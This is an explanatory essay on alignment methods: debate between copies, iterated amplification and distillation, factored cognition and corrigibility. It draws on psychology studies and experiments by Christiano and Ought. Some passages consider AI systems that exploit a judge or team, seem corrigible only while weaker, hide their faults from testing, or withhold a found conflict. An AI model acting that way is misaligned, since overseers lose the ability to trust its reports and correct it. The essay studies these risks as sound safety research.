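Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested something closer to a debate. They asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events, and the first guesses were typically off by about 131 years. Then 51 students guessed again. The other 50 had to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new guess based on those reasons. Herzog and Hertwig averaged each student's two guesses, and separately averaged first guesses from different students.

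| Source of the second guess | Reduction in error | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same student, guessing again | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| Same student, arguing against the first guess | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| Another student | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

Arguing with oneself therefore improved accuracy a little over half as much as asking someone else, though 12 of the 50 students became less accurate. However, White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with a different measure of accuracy and found that arguing against a guess helped no more than guessing again. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, defended their own measure but agreed that the result depends on the measure.

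A much larger data set gives a better idea of how much a person can improve an estimate by averaging their own guesses. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated how many objects were in a large container. They divided the error in a guess into three parts: an error shared by the whole crowd, a bias particular to the person, and random noise that varies between guesses. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging different people's guesses also removes their personal biases.

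The variance of the personal biases was about twice that of the noise. If we set them at 2 and 1 and ignore the crowd's shared error, the expected squared errors are:

- One guess: 2 + 1 = 3
- Two guesses from one person: 2 + 1/2 = 2.5
- A thousand guesses from one person: 2 + 1/1,000 = 2.001
- One guess each from two people: (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5

By this measure, a thousand copies of one agent would be less useful than a single different agent. The ratio could be quite different for a brain-like AGI, and nobody can measure it yet.

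Averaging two guesses from the same casino visitor reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when the visitor made both at the same time, and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. Visitors chose when to guess, so the delay may not explain the whole difference, and van Dolder and van den Assem note that a pre-registered replication found no benefit from delay. If the benefit is real, an old snapshot might be a more independent critic than a fresh copy, though also a less capable one.

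These studies may make debate between copies look worse than it is. The people were averaging their guesses, so a correct guess had no more weight than a wrong one. In a debate, a copy needs only one decisive objection that the judge can check, and it could spend hours looking for it. The copy also needn't see the first answer until it has worked out its own, whereas people remember their first guess and tend to stay near it.

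In other ways, the studies may make debate look better than it is. Someone who guesses again three weeks later has had time to forget and to learn, while two copies fresh from one snapshot are identical. The students who improved on each other's guesses also had separate lives and educations, and two AGIs raised separately on the same books and websites might have far more in common than those students did. Developers could raise one separate agent and have it recheck a sample of the debates between copies, which would require one extra training run instead of one for every debater. That agent would catch only the errors it didn't share with the copies. Large groups of separate people can share errors too. In the 2015 casino competition, the combined estimate of more than 160,000 people was 86% too high.

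## How does iterated amplification train an AI?

Iterated amplification also runs many copies of one model, but the copies help a person answer a question instead of arguing against each other. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that lack a training signal, meaning a measure of how well the model is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can reliably judge which of two designs for a city's transport system is better, and waiting ten years to see how a design worked out would make training very slow.

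A person can still break such a question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost, whom it would serve badly and how often it would break down. If a model can answer these adequately, the person can combine the answers into a better judgement than the model would have made alone. The model then trains on that judgement.

### One round of training

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. The network security example below comes from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

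1. The developers draw a question from a broad collection, such as how to defend a company's servers and routers.
2. H asks a subquestion, perhaps about attacks on the servers, and a copy of X answers it.
3. H reads the answer and asks another, perhaps about attacks on the routers, and then one about how the two kinds of attack might interact.
4. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer to the original question.
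5. The developers train X to give that answer when it sees only the original question.
6. They start again with the improved X.

The first four steps are amplification and the fifth is distillation. As a recursion, the whole procedure is

Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ))

Here Xₙ is the model after n rounds, and Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ) is the team of H and several copies of Xₙ. Distill trains a single fast model, Xₙ₊₁, on the team's answers.

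The untrained model X₀ gives random answers, so H ignores them and answers the questions H can handle alone. X₁ learns to copy these simple answers. With X₁'s help, H can answer slightly harder questions. X₂ learns to copy those answers, and so on. H and the model together should always be a little better than the model alone, which gives the model something to learn from.

H would have to answer a great many questions this way, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to imitate H's part. H′ learns which subquestion H would ask next and how H would combine the answers, and it produces the training examples for X. H′ should need much less data than X because it doesn't have to learn to solve whole problems. H has to keep supplying some new examples, since X's answers change as it improves and H′ must learn how H would respond to them.

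Debate also breaks a dispute into smaller questions, but the player answering them is trained to defend one side. In amplification, an independent copy answers each subquestion and isn't trained to defend a side.

### One answer in place of 625

Suppose H always splits a question into five subquestions, and the problem needs four levels of splitting. The bottom level then has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 small questions.

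| Model | Who produced its training answers | Small questions behind one answer |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | H alone | 1 |
| X₂ | H with copies of X₁ | 5 |
| X₃ | H with copies of X₂ | 25 |
| X₄ | H with copies of X₃ | 125 |
| X₅ | H with copies of X₄ | 625 |

If people did all this work themselves, they would answer the 625 small questions and combine answers 156 times. At ten minutes per answer or combination, one problem would take about 130 hours. With distillation, H combines only five answers for each training question, and X₅ answers the whole problem in a single step.

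X₅ does this without working through 625 questions. Christiano and colleagues split questions only to produce training data, and they expect the trained model to find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. This makes the model fast, but a person can't check X₅'s answer by reading the 625 smaller answers, because nobody wrote them down. If the model can't find a good shortcut, its answer will be worse than the full tree's.

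The team of copies needs to do only slightly better than one copy. According to Christiano and colleagues, a 10% improvement would still provide a useful training signal. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if the work is hard to do in parallel. But people have to be able to split the problem into parts, and for much of human knowledge it's doubtful that they can.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

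DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, as Paul Christiano explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019). Given a position, its neural network estimates which move the program will choose and which player will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using these estimates to decide which moves and replies to explore. The search usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. Training then moves the network's estimate of the best move towards the result of the search, so the next search starts from better estimates.

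This general method is called expert iteration. A fast learner combined with a search forms a slow expert, and the learner trains to imitate that expert.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | The network | X |
| Slower and better system | Tree search using the network | H consulting copies of X |
| What the model learns to predict | The move the search chose | The answer H gave |
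| Outside check | Who won the game | None |

The comparison does not hold in the last row. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that someone eventually wins a game of Go, even if both players move at random, and that this result keeps the network's training tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the reason for running the 2018 experiments.

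Suppose H always forgets maintenance when comparing the costs of two transport designs. X₁ learns to leave it out, H and the copies of X₁ leave it out again, and no result exposes the mistake. By contrast, a Go program that neglected the corners of the board would lose games and learn to stop neglecting them. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, which includes H's value judgements as well as H's grasp of the facts.

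Christiano sees the lack of a score as a reason to want the method. For most things people care about, nobody knows how to write a score that a powerful system could safely maximise. He argues that tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would therefore be dangerous, while letting a well-meaning model think for longer might make it both cleverer and better behaved.

### Five tasks with known answers

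Christiano and colleagues tested whether training would be stable without a score. They chose five small computer science problems and replaced H with a hand-written program that could split each problem but could not solve it efficiently. The table shows how often training called this program.

| Task | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after many repeats of one shuffle | Do half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
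| Work out a variable defined in terms of other variables | Work out the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point nearer the label and ask again | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest route through a network | Find the first stop, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up all the values that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

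For example, to find where a card ends up after 40 repeats of the same shuffle, the program asked X where the card would be after 20. It then asked where a card starting from that position would be after 20 more. X could look at the whole shuffle, but the program saw only X's answers and single facts it looked up, such as where one shuffle sends one card. These facts were always correct.

Problems started at size 8 and grew towards 64, getting harder each time X matched at least 85% of its training answers. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The model trained on true answers needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed at most 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem. This difference matters a great deal if a person has to supply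 the demonstrations.

X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below. These small errors can compound quickly. If X stayed at 99% accuracy on two or three shuffles, and each harder level needed two correct answers from the level below, accuracy on 32 to 63 shuffles would be 0.99 to the power of 16, or about 85%, even if distillation added no errors. In practice, X's accuracy on the easiest questions quickly approached 100%, so it had better answers to learn from at the harder levels.

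The program also detected some mistakes. To find a shortest route, it queried X for the first stop and checked that the stop was directly connected to the start. If the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent, it could return a question mark instead of a guess. H could do the same in a real task, but only for mistakes H could recognise.

These results show that the cycle can work when someone already has a correct way to split the problem. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had not yet used a human trainer, because that would introduce complications, but planned to.

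### Parts of the scheme in language models

Language models can now fill the role of X much better than the small networks of 2018 could, and some training methods resemble one half of the cycle or the other. For instance, Khan and colleagues used a simple kind of amplification when they had a second model pick the best of a debater's drafts. If they had then trained the debater to write the chosen draft on its first attempt, they would have completed one round of something like iterated amplification, with a model selecting for persuasiveness in place of H's judgement.

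*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a method called "Distillation and Amplification" for training language-model agents. DeepSeek, a larger model, produced five million examples by working through tasks on computers and websites. A smaller student model learned from these examples and from deliberately faulty commands, such as a flight booking for a date in the past. It later learned to correct failed answers with the help of a critique. But DeepSeek was stronger than the student from the start and didn't improve along with it. The method transfers ability from a large model to a smaller one, and offers no obvious way to surpass the best existing model.

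*EnsemW2S* (2025) comes nearer to the original idea, because several weak models together supervise a stronger one. The weak models train on data that people can label. The method combines their predictions for each token, or small piece of text, and the stronger model learns from the result. The stronger model improved significantly, on data like the training data and on data unlike it. But every weak model works on the same question, and nobody splits the question into parts or decides how the parts fit together. Neither project tests whether a person who coordinates copies of a model can keep improving that model round after round.

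### Why the last model might be trustworthy

The safety argument for iterated amplification is an induction. It is meant to show that the first model is trustworthy and that each round, if it starts from a trustworthy model, produces another one.

1. X₁ is trustworthy, because it imitates H on simple questions.
2. If Xₙ is trustworthy, so is the team of H and several copies of Xₙ.
3. If the team is trustworthy, so is the model distilled from it, Xₙ₊₁.

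If all three statements are true, every later model is trustworthy, including models far more capable than H. The scheme is attractive because whenever H judges a superhuman answer, H has help from a model almost as capable as the one that gave it.

The statement about teams could be false even if every member means well. Suppose one copy lists a company's most expensive employees and another drafts their dismissal letters. Neither would notice that everyone on the list had recently complained about safety, though a single person doing the whole job might.

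Distillation could fail if the new model matches the team's answers in training but behaves differently on questions it never saw. The risk may also depend on how the new model learns. In the 2018 experiments, X learned to predict the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications, developers would instead learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximise it. Training would then reward X for finding answers that the team overrates, as debate rewards a debater for finding arguments that the judge overrates.

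Ofer, a commenter on Christiano's post, thought that safe distillation was the hardest part of the approach and that solving it would probably make the approach slow. In 2019 he guessed how much longer OpenAI would take to build an AGI by iterated amplification with safe distillation than by working as fast as it could. He gave a 5% chance that the safe version would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times as long, and 60% for at most a hundred times. He still called amplification perhaps the most promising approach.

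Christiano had been more hopeful. Ofer quoted him as writing in 2017 that there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy would eventually work for state-of-the-art model-free agents. A model-free agent learns which actions lead to reward without using a world model to plan, so the estimate doesn't cover a brain-like AGI.

### Errors that build up, and errors that get repaired

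In the induction, a model is either trustworthy or not, but a model could lose a little trustworthiness in each round. Suppose each round keeps 98% of what matters about H's values and judgement, and nobody repairs the loss. About 82% (0.98^10) is left after ten rounds, and about 13% after a hundred.

Christiano answers in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility* that losses need not build up like this, because a good enough AI would help to repair them. He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Such an AI may slightly misunderstand what its overseer wants, but it knows that the overseer would like it to understand better, so it helps to correct the misunderstanding. It also tries to build successors that share the overseer's preferences instead of its own distorted version of them. In amplification,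 H and the copies would therefore keep correcting any drift, unless it became large enough to destroy their corrigibility.

He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because a small misstep in a ravine leads back to the path. In the numerical example, if the overseers restored a tenth of everything missing after each round, the total would level off at about 85% instead of falling towards zero. If they restored half, it would level off at about 98%.

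This works only if an AI can start out imperfectly corrigible. Christiano thinks it can, because the most important predictions are easy. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want to be misled, and a smarter AI should be better at predicting such things. He reports Yudkowsky's objection that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is smarter. Christiano disagrees because he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than to be a principle that it explicitly considers and might reject. He concedes that if an AI has to learn corrigible reasoning, the learning can fail in unfamiliar situations, and corrigibility doesn't protect against that.

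*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues this last point by comparing AI developers to engineers who may test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The engineers can quickly fix every leak that appears on the lake, but after that, more testing teaches them nothing, and they need a theory of how the ocean differs. The essay argues that developers can similarly train away the bad behaviour they see without knowing whether they have removed its cause, and that an AI that wants to help would be guessing about its own future behaviour almost as much as they are. It grants that each repair improves the odds, but concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. The essay supports this conclusion with a series of thought experiments about how minds might go wrong, so its confidence seems too high.

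Still, the objection shows that the repair argument depends on overseers being able to detect the losses. Suppose they perfectly repair every loss they can detect, but a quarter of each round's 2% loss is undetectable. About 95% would remain after ten rounds and 61% after a hundred. The changes the essay compares to the storm include learning from long experience, thinking hard about one's own motives and noticing one's habitual mistakes. A language model with fixed weights can avoid most of these between rounds, but a brain-like AGI would go through them all the time.

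### What distillation gives the developers

Distillation makes it easier to find and repair errors, because it has four properties that ordinary learning from experience may lack.

In distillation, the target is the team's answers to a list of questions, so the developers can measure how closely the new model matches them. If the model answers the transport question differently, they can look up the team's answer and the subquestions that led to it.

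The student is also separate from its teacher. Training X₅ doesn't have to change X₄, so the developers can ask both the same questions and compare their answers. If X₅ turns out worse, they can go back to using X₄.

Because the models are separate, the developers can finish training X₅ and test it before it helps H with anything. If they find a fault then, it has not yet affected the answers that X₆ will learn from.

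Finally, the developers can repeat distillation as often as they like. They can discard a faulty X₅ and train another from the same answers, perhaps with a different method or with extra examples aimed at the fault. They can also train several and keep the best, although selecting models by their test results may favour one that hides its faults well.

Developers get all four only if they run the rounds one at a time. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran amplification and distillation in parallel, training a single X throughout. To keep training stable, the copies that answered subquestions used an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training data. The teacher therefore lagged slightly behind the student, and the procedure had no built-in pause to inspect either. The target was still well defined, and the developers could have saved and tested a copy of X at any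 time, but they would have had to choose when to stop.

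## Can what one agent knows be split into separate subquestions?

Iterated amplification and debate both depend on splitting hard questions into easier ones. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, calls this factored cognition. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people could solve essentially any important problem this way if they split it finely enough.

Under the rules that Ought described in 2018, each worker gets one question and perhaps 15 minutes to take notes, ask subquestions and write a reply. A different person answers each subquestion, knowing only what it contains. A subquestion can include a link to something long, such as a book, for that person to consult.

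These rules prevent anyone from building up an unwritten understanding of the problem. Ought wanted this for safety, because a bad result would then have to come from a series of written steps that people had approved. A brain-like AGI works in almost the opposite way, because nearly everything it knows is in a world model and a value function that nobody wrote.

In principle, such a team can run any computer program, since one worker can carry out each instruction. It remains uncertain whether workers with 15 minutes each can find the right method. Ought expected particular trouble with problems that people solve only after long study, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. Someone who reaches that exercise by reading the book has already solved dozens of easier ones.

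### Finding a split and checking one

Rohin Shah distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, every correct answer has a tree of subquestions that leads to it, and a person can check each step. In the strong version, people can also find the tree. Amplification needs the strong version because the human has to choose the subquestions. The weak version is enough for debate, because the debaters find the tree and the judge only checks part of it.

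Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on the hypothesis, illustrates the difference with a university-level proof in linear algebra. He splits it into seven claims, including λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Someone who has never studied linear algebra can check this equation by multiplying out the bracket, but probably couldn't have written the proof. Only two of the seven claims require the judge to learn concepts from the field. Harth is therefore fairly optimistic about debate and doubts that amplification could produce a superintelligent answerer.

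### Knowledge that waits for a cue

Byrnes doubts the hypothesis because of how he thinks a mind stores knowledge. In a comment on one of Harth's essays, he described understanding as countless small routines running in parallel. Most do nothing most of the time, but each becomes active when it detects a situation it applies to.

His example is the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac. The rule has many exceptions, but programmers can rely on it because other routines detect these exceptions. One responds to file paths, which differ between the two systems. Others respond to code for buttons and menus, or to calls to a system library.

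Suppose H is planning a program for Mac users and asks one copy of the model whether Python runs the same on Mac and Windows. The copy says yes. Without mentioning Macs, H then asks another copy to write the part that saves a report, and it uses a Windows file path. The program fails, although either copy would have noticed the problem if it had seen both the path and the plan. Byrnes compares factored cognition to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving. If a colleague later suggests something the presenter tried last week without success, the presenter isn't there to object.

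If H asked for the exceptions in advance, a job that relies on 50 rules with 20 exceptions each would produce a list of 1,000 warnings, of which perhaps three matter. A programmer working alone never has to read such a list, because reading the code reminds them of the relevant exceptions.

The objection is somewhat weaker when all the workers are copies of one brain-like AGI. When the copy that gave the report leaves the meeting, the others still know everything it knew when they were copied. Any copy that looks at a piece of code has the same routines for noticing problems. The copies miss a problem mainly when its signs are spread across pieces that different copies see.

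If five copies each receive a random fifth of the facts, two related facts go to the same copy one time in five, and three related facts one time in 25. The developers could have extra copies compare the pieces. The 625 small questions in the earlier amplification example form 195,000 pairs, which might be few enough to compare, but about 40 million groups of three. A sensible split would do much better than a random one by keeping related facts together. But H would have to know which facts are related, and sometimes the problem can't be solved until someone discovers that.

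### Lasers, algorithms and the people who know both

In 2021 Byrnes made a similar argument from his own experience of engineering teams. Ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much of the same material. He thinks that if 100 people each spent a tenth as long on the job, the project would fail because nobody would understand their own task well enough to do it.

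He blames leaky abstractions, simplified descriptions that omit details that later turn out to matter. In his last job, he often sketched the algorithms, read the specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed, all on the same project. He wasn't the best at any of these tasks, but sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change the algorithm, or a chip problem disappeared once someone realised the users needed something slightly different.

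Suppose the laser in a sensor is twice as noisy as the specification allows. A worker whose only task is to find a quieter laser may report that none fits the budget. Someone who also knows the software might suggest averaging four readings, which halves random noise. Someone who knows the users as well might realise that they won't mind the wait. A copy that knows all about lasers and averaging still can't propose this fix with confidence unless H tells it about the users.

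Large organisations build aircraft and operating systems by dividing up the work. The essay that Byrnes commented on explains that this can succeed because a good split hides complexity. Three teams can each write 300,000 lines of a 900,000-line program if each team needs only a short description of how the other two parts behave. One reader objected that real projects split less neatly. A team writing an Android app, for instance, would lose a lot by ignoring the iPhone team's existing design work. Engineers on large projects also work together for months or years and change the descriptions when they turn out to be wrong. Ought's workers can't do this because each has only 15 minutes.

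Byrnes called himself cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition. He thought even its strongest supporters claimed only that it might work and was worth trying.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

In *Intuition*, Harth quotes Shah's well-known example of knowledge that seems impossible to split. When people gave the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan very hard problems, he answered immediately. In Shah's telling, Ramanujan explained that he had asked himself what the answer should be and realised it should be a continued fraction, a number written as fractions nested inside fractions. He then asked himself which one, and got the answer. Shah said this did not sound very decomposable and that such flashes of intuition would be the hard cases.

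Harth thinks all thinking is like this. People don't know how they catch a ball or how the answer to 8 × 5 comes to mind, but they seldom call these intuition, because neither seems to need explaining. He uses "primitive", a term he credits to Alex Turner, for anything a mind can do in a single step from its own point of view. A chess professional probably has primitives for judging positions, while a beginner has to work through the moves.

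A worker can use a primitive even though nobody can split it into subquestions. If H asks Ramanujan a small question, Ramanujan can answer it by intuition, and H only needs to combine that answer with others. This is the simplest reply to Shah's example, and it works well for a brain-like AGI, since every copy has all the primitives the agent had when the developers saved the snapshot. But it gives up some of the safety that Ought wanted, because a written record of the steps doesn't reveal much if most of the thinking happens within one step.

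People can also check an intuition without knowing where it came from. In Ramanujan's case, someone could work out the first few digits of the continued fraction and see whether they fit the problem. Christiano argues in his 2018 essay *Argument, intuition, and recursion* that argument and intuition can improve each other. People build an argument from small intuitive judgements, then use its conclusion to correct their quick intuition about the whole question. This process is close to how amplification trains a model. It depends on finding an argument that people can check, so it helps little when a dispute ends in an obfuscated argument.

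### Learning that takes longer than one turn

The harder problem is how workers acquire new primitives, which Harth says usually come from talent and from seeing many examples. According to a popular saying, which he thinks is probably not literally true, it takes 10,000 hours to master a field. That would be 40,000 turns of 15 minutes, with each worker starting again from the same point, whereas an agent that stays with the problem can keep what it learns.

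Harth uses a toy model to show how much this could matter. He assumes that people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it, so each answer increases their understanding by a fixed fraction c. After t questions, understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose a worker has an hour to ask 20 subquestions, a whole team answers each one, and each answer adds 10% to the worker's understanding. That understanding grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 7. A person thinking alone for years might gain only 0.01% from each question but ask 100,000 of them, so their understanding would grow by a factor of 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. Nobody has measured the actual gain per question, and Harth acknowledges that real progress comes in jumps.

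Shah wasn't convinced, because amplification aims to imitate a far larger team than Harth had in mind. If every person asks two subquestions, a tree 99 levels deep contains around 10³⁰ people. With perfect distillation, imitating them all would take 99 rounds of training. Shah expects a team that large to reason very differently from an individual, and thinks it could succeed by trying huge numbers of approaches instead of waiting for an insight. But nearly all of that work would then happen inside distillation, which would have to compress the work without losing the parts that matter.

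### Skills that people can't describe

The answer to a subquestion is normally in words, so it can miss tacit knowledge, which guides what people do even though they can't fully state it. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) compared how well people controlled a simulated system with how well they answered written questions about it afterwards.

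One of the systems was a sugar factory. Players chose the number of workers each turn and tried to keep output at 9,000 tonnes. With workers counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tonnes, the hidden rule was

new output = 2 × workers − previous output

plus a random change of −1, 0 or +1. If the factory has just made 6,000 tonnes and the player hires 900 workers, output jumps to about 12,000. If the player keeps the same 900 workers, it drops back to about 6,000. To settle near the target, the player has to hire 700 or 800 workers first and then about 900.

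Practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also talked through what they were doing as they worked.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of questions. In these tasks, the people who controlled the system best sometimes gave the worst answers. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) suggested in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge* that good controllers keep the system close to the target and so see few of its other states, while poor controllers see many and can answer more questions about them. Two experiments supported this explanation, but it doesn't obviously explain why instruction improved people's answers without improving their control.

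Experts also omit things they could say if prompted. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck (*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, 2014). They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the three surgeons left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. When the surgeons later described the operation in interviews, they mentioned about 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and about 31 after structured questioning.

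Three surgeons are a very small sample, but good questions recovered less than half of what they had missed, and the decisions they left out while teaching are the ones H would most want to know about. With a brain-like AGI, a questioner can partly avoid this problem by giving a copy a small task instead of asking it for a description. A copy that can't explain how it runs a sugar factory can still run one in a simulation while the developers watch. The developers would see what it does in the situations they thought to simulate, but not why.

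### What happened when people tried it

Ought's experiments first had people split up tasks, then switched to having them split up the evaluation of an expert's work. In the experiment published by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine it.

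Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as a subclaim and the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that step was to be true. A claim passed only if judges accepted every step. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on arguments about 49 reviews.

| What the judges had | True claims that passed | Passing claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
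| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so the deepest arguments improved accuracy modestly. Even this is a best case, because Ought chose the pass mark for each row separately after seeing the results. With two other pass marks, accuracy for the deepest arguments was 59% and 55%. The results also don't show whether adding subclaims made a significant difference.

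So many true claims failed partly because every step had to pass. The deepest arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If judges accepted each step of a true claim 81% of the time, independently of the other steps, about 41% of true claims would pass at that length.

The reviews also contained meaning that no short quotation could convey. One false claim, that a film was about activists at high school, was supported by quotations calling the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Remarks throughout the review, including one that a character had graduated from college, made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults. But a rebuttal could contain only short quotations, and it was hard to find one that corrected the impression. In other cases, a reviewer conveyed over two paragraphs that a film was good or original without ever stating it. A judge who saw only one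 step might miss what anyone who read the review would understand.

Another project had people take turns on a mathematics problem, each continuing from what the last person had left. In a comment on *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben, an organiser, said that little could be concluded about the larger scientific question, partly because of differences in the teams and the software. He compared the relay to leaving his own project for a week and coming back to it. The comparison is imperfect because a person or a brain-like AGI returning to its own project would remember much that it never wrote down.

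Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who didn't know the material and had at most 30 minutes each. Shah didn't expect a small group to solve it either, at least without additional tricks. But he thought Ought had chosen such hard tests because success would be persuasive, and that failure would not show that factored cognition was impossible.

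### A million steps with a known method

Much longer chains of small steps can succeed when someone already knows how to split the job. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

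Each call to the model produced one move, using only the current position, the previous move and a written strategy. The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead, discarding any that were badly formatted or too long. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, was fairly small even then, but the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Voting works very well if errors are independent. A model that gets one move in 500 wrong would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle. If a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of a wrong move falls to (0.002/0.998)³, or about eight in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is less than 1%. Voting wouldn't remove an error that the model makes every time.

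However, every question included the strategy, and each position contained everything needed to choose the next move. Like the 2018 amplification experiments, where hand-written programs split the questions, the result supports the claim that many small steps can reliably carry out a known method. It provides almost no evidence about whether workers could have found the method. There is no such method for dividing up a film review or a laser design.

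### Learning how to split

Amplification already trains a model, H′, to imitate how H splits questions. A team could also use factored cognition to choose its own method. Ought suggested first asking "What approach should we take?" and then asking other workers to carry it out. The team could put much more effort into choosing an approach than any one worker could.

Harth objects that finding the right questions is a large part of the work, possibly most of it. People often see what to ask next only after several earlier questions have produced nothing useful. He restructured his own essays this way, and some of his early drafts answered questions that turned out not to matter. H can pass on what the team has learned so far, but has to guess which parts the next worker will need.

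Early attempts to automate splitting worked poorly. Ought reported that language models reached 30% accuracy on Complex Web Questions, a set of factual questions that require several steps, but that result is years old and is weak evidence about current models.

A brain-like AGI would probably learn to split problems well. Byrnes thinks a mind learns from reward to break problems down and abandon dead ends, much as it learns to play a video game. But then the agent would be deciding how to divide its own work, using a skill that may itself be tacit. H could no longer guarantee that a person would have chosen each step, and that guarantee was much of the reason for splitting the work.

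### Getting answers from one agent in pieces

For a single brain-like AGI, the usefulness of separate questions depends on what kind of knowledge the questioner wants.

| Knowledge the developers want | What separate copies can provide | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as what a function in a program does | The answer, which other copies can check | Little, if the fact is easy to state |
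| An exception to a rule | A warning, if the copy sees the relevant material | Exceptions whose cues lie in different pieces |
| A practised skill | A demonstration on a small task | How the agent does it |
| A concept that the agent has yet to form | Raw material for it | The concept, if it takes long experience |

The table suggests that developers should include the material itself in the question wherever possible. A copy asked to list risks may forget to mention file paths but notice a bad path in code it can see.

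The developers could also let one copy work through all the pieces in order and keep what it learned from each. This would catch many of the exceptions that isolated copies miss, and could let the copy form new concepts. But it would also let the copy build up the unwritten understanding that Ought's rules are designed to prevent, so the developers would again have to trust one agent with the whole problem.

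Developers might do better to combine the two methods. Suppose 625 isolated copies each check one piece of a software update and find nothing wrong, but a copy that has studied the whole update says it isn't safe. The developers can ask that copy which pieces conflict. If it names the Windows file path and the plan to release the program for Mac, a fresh copy, or even a person, can check those two pieces without comparing all 195,000 pairs. This check requires only the weak version of the hypothesis, because the copy that studied the whole update has already found the split. This approach doesn't help if that copy senses that something is wrong but can't trace it to particular pieces, or if it notices the conflict and has a reason not to report it.

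## Does anything in a lifelong learner do the work of distillation?

Distillation trains one model to give quickly the answers that a team reaches slowly. People do something similar on their own. A learner driver has to think about the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever, but a year later can change gear while talking. A brain-like AGI would probably speed up its own thinking similarly. Distillation also gives developers a defined target and a student separate from its teacher, and lets them inspect the student before it helps with anything and repeat the training as often as they like. It is less clear that a lifelong learner would offer any of these.

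### Planning that becomes habit

An agent can choose an action by planning with its world model, or act from habit by taking the option with the highest stored value. Planning takes longer but adjusts as soon as the agent learns that something has changed.

*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) reports results with Dyna, a family of agents that learn alternately from the world and from their own model of it. In outline, a Dyna agent works as follows.

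1. It acts, and moves the stored value of that action towards the result.
2. It updates its world model with what happened.
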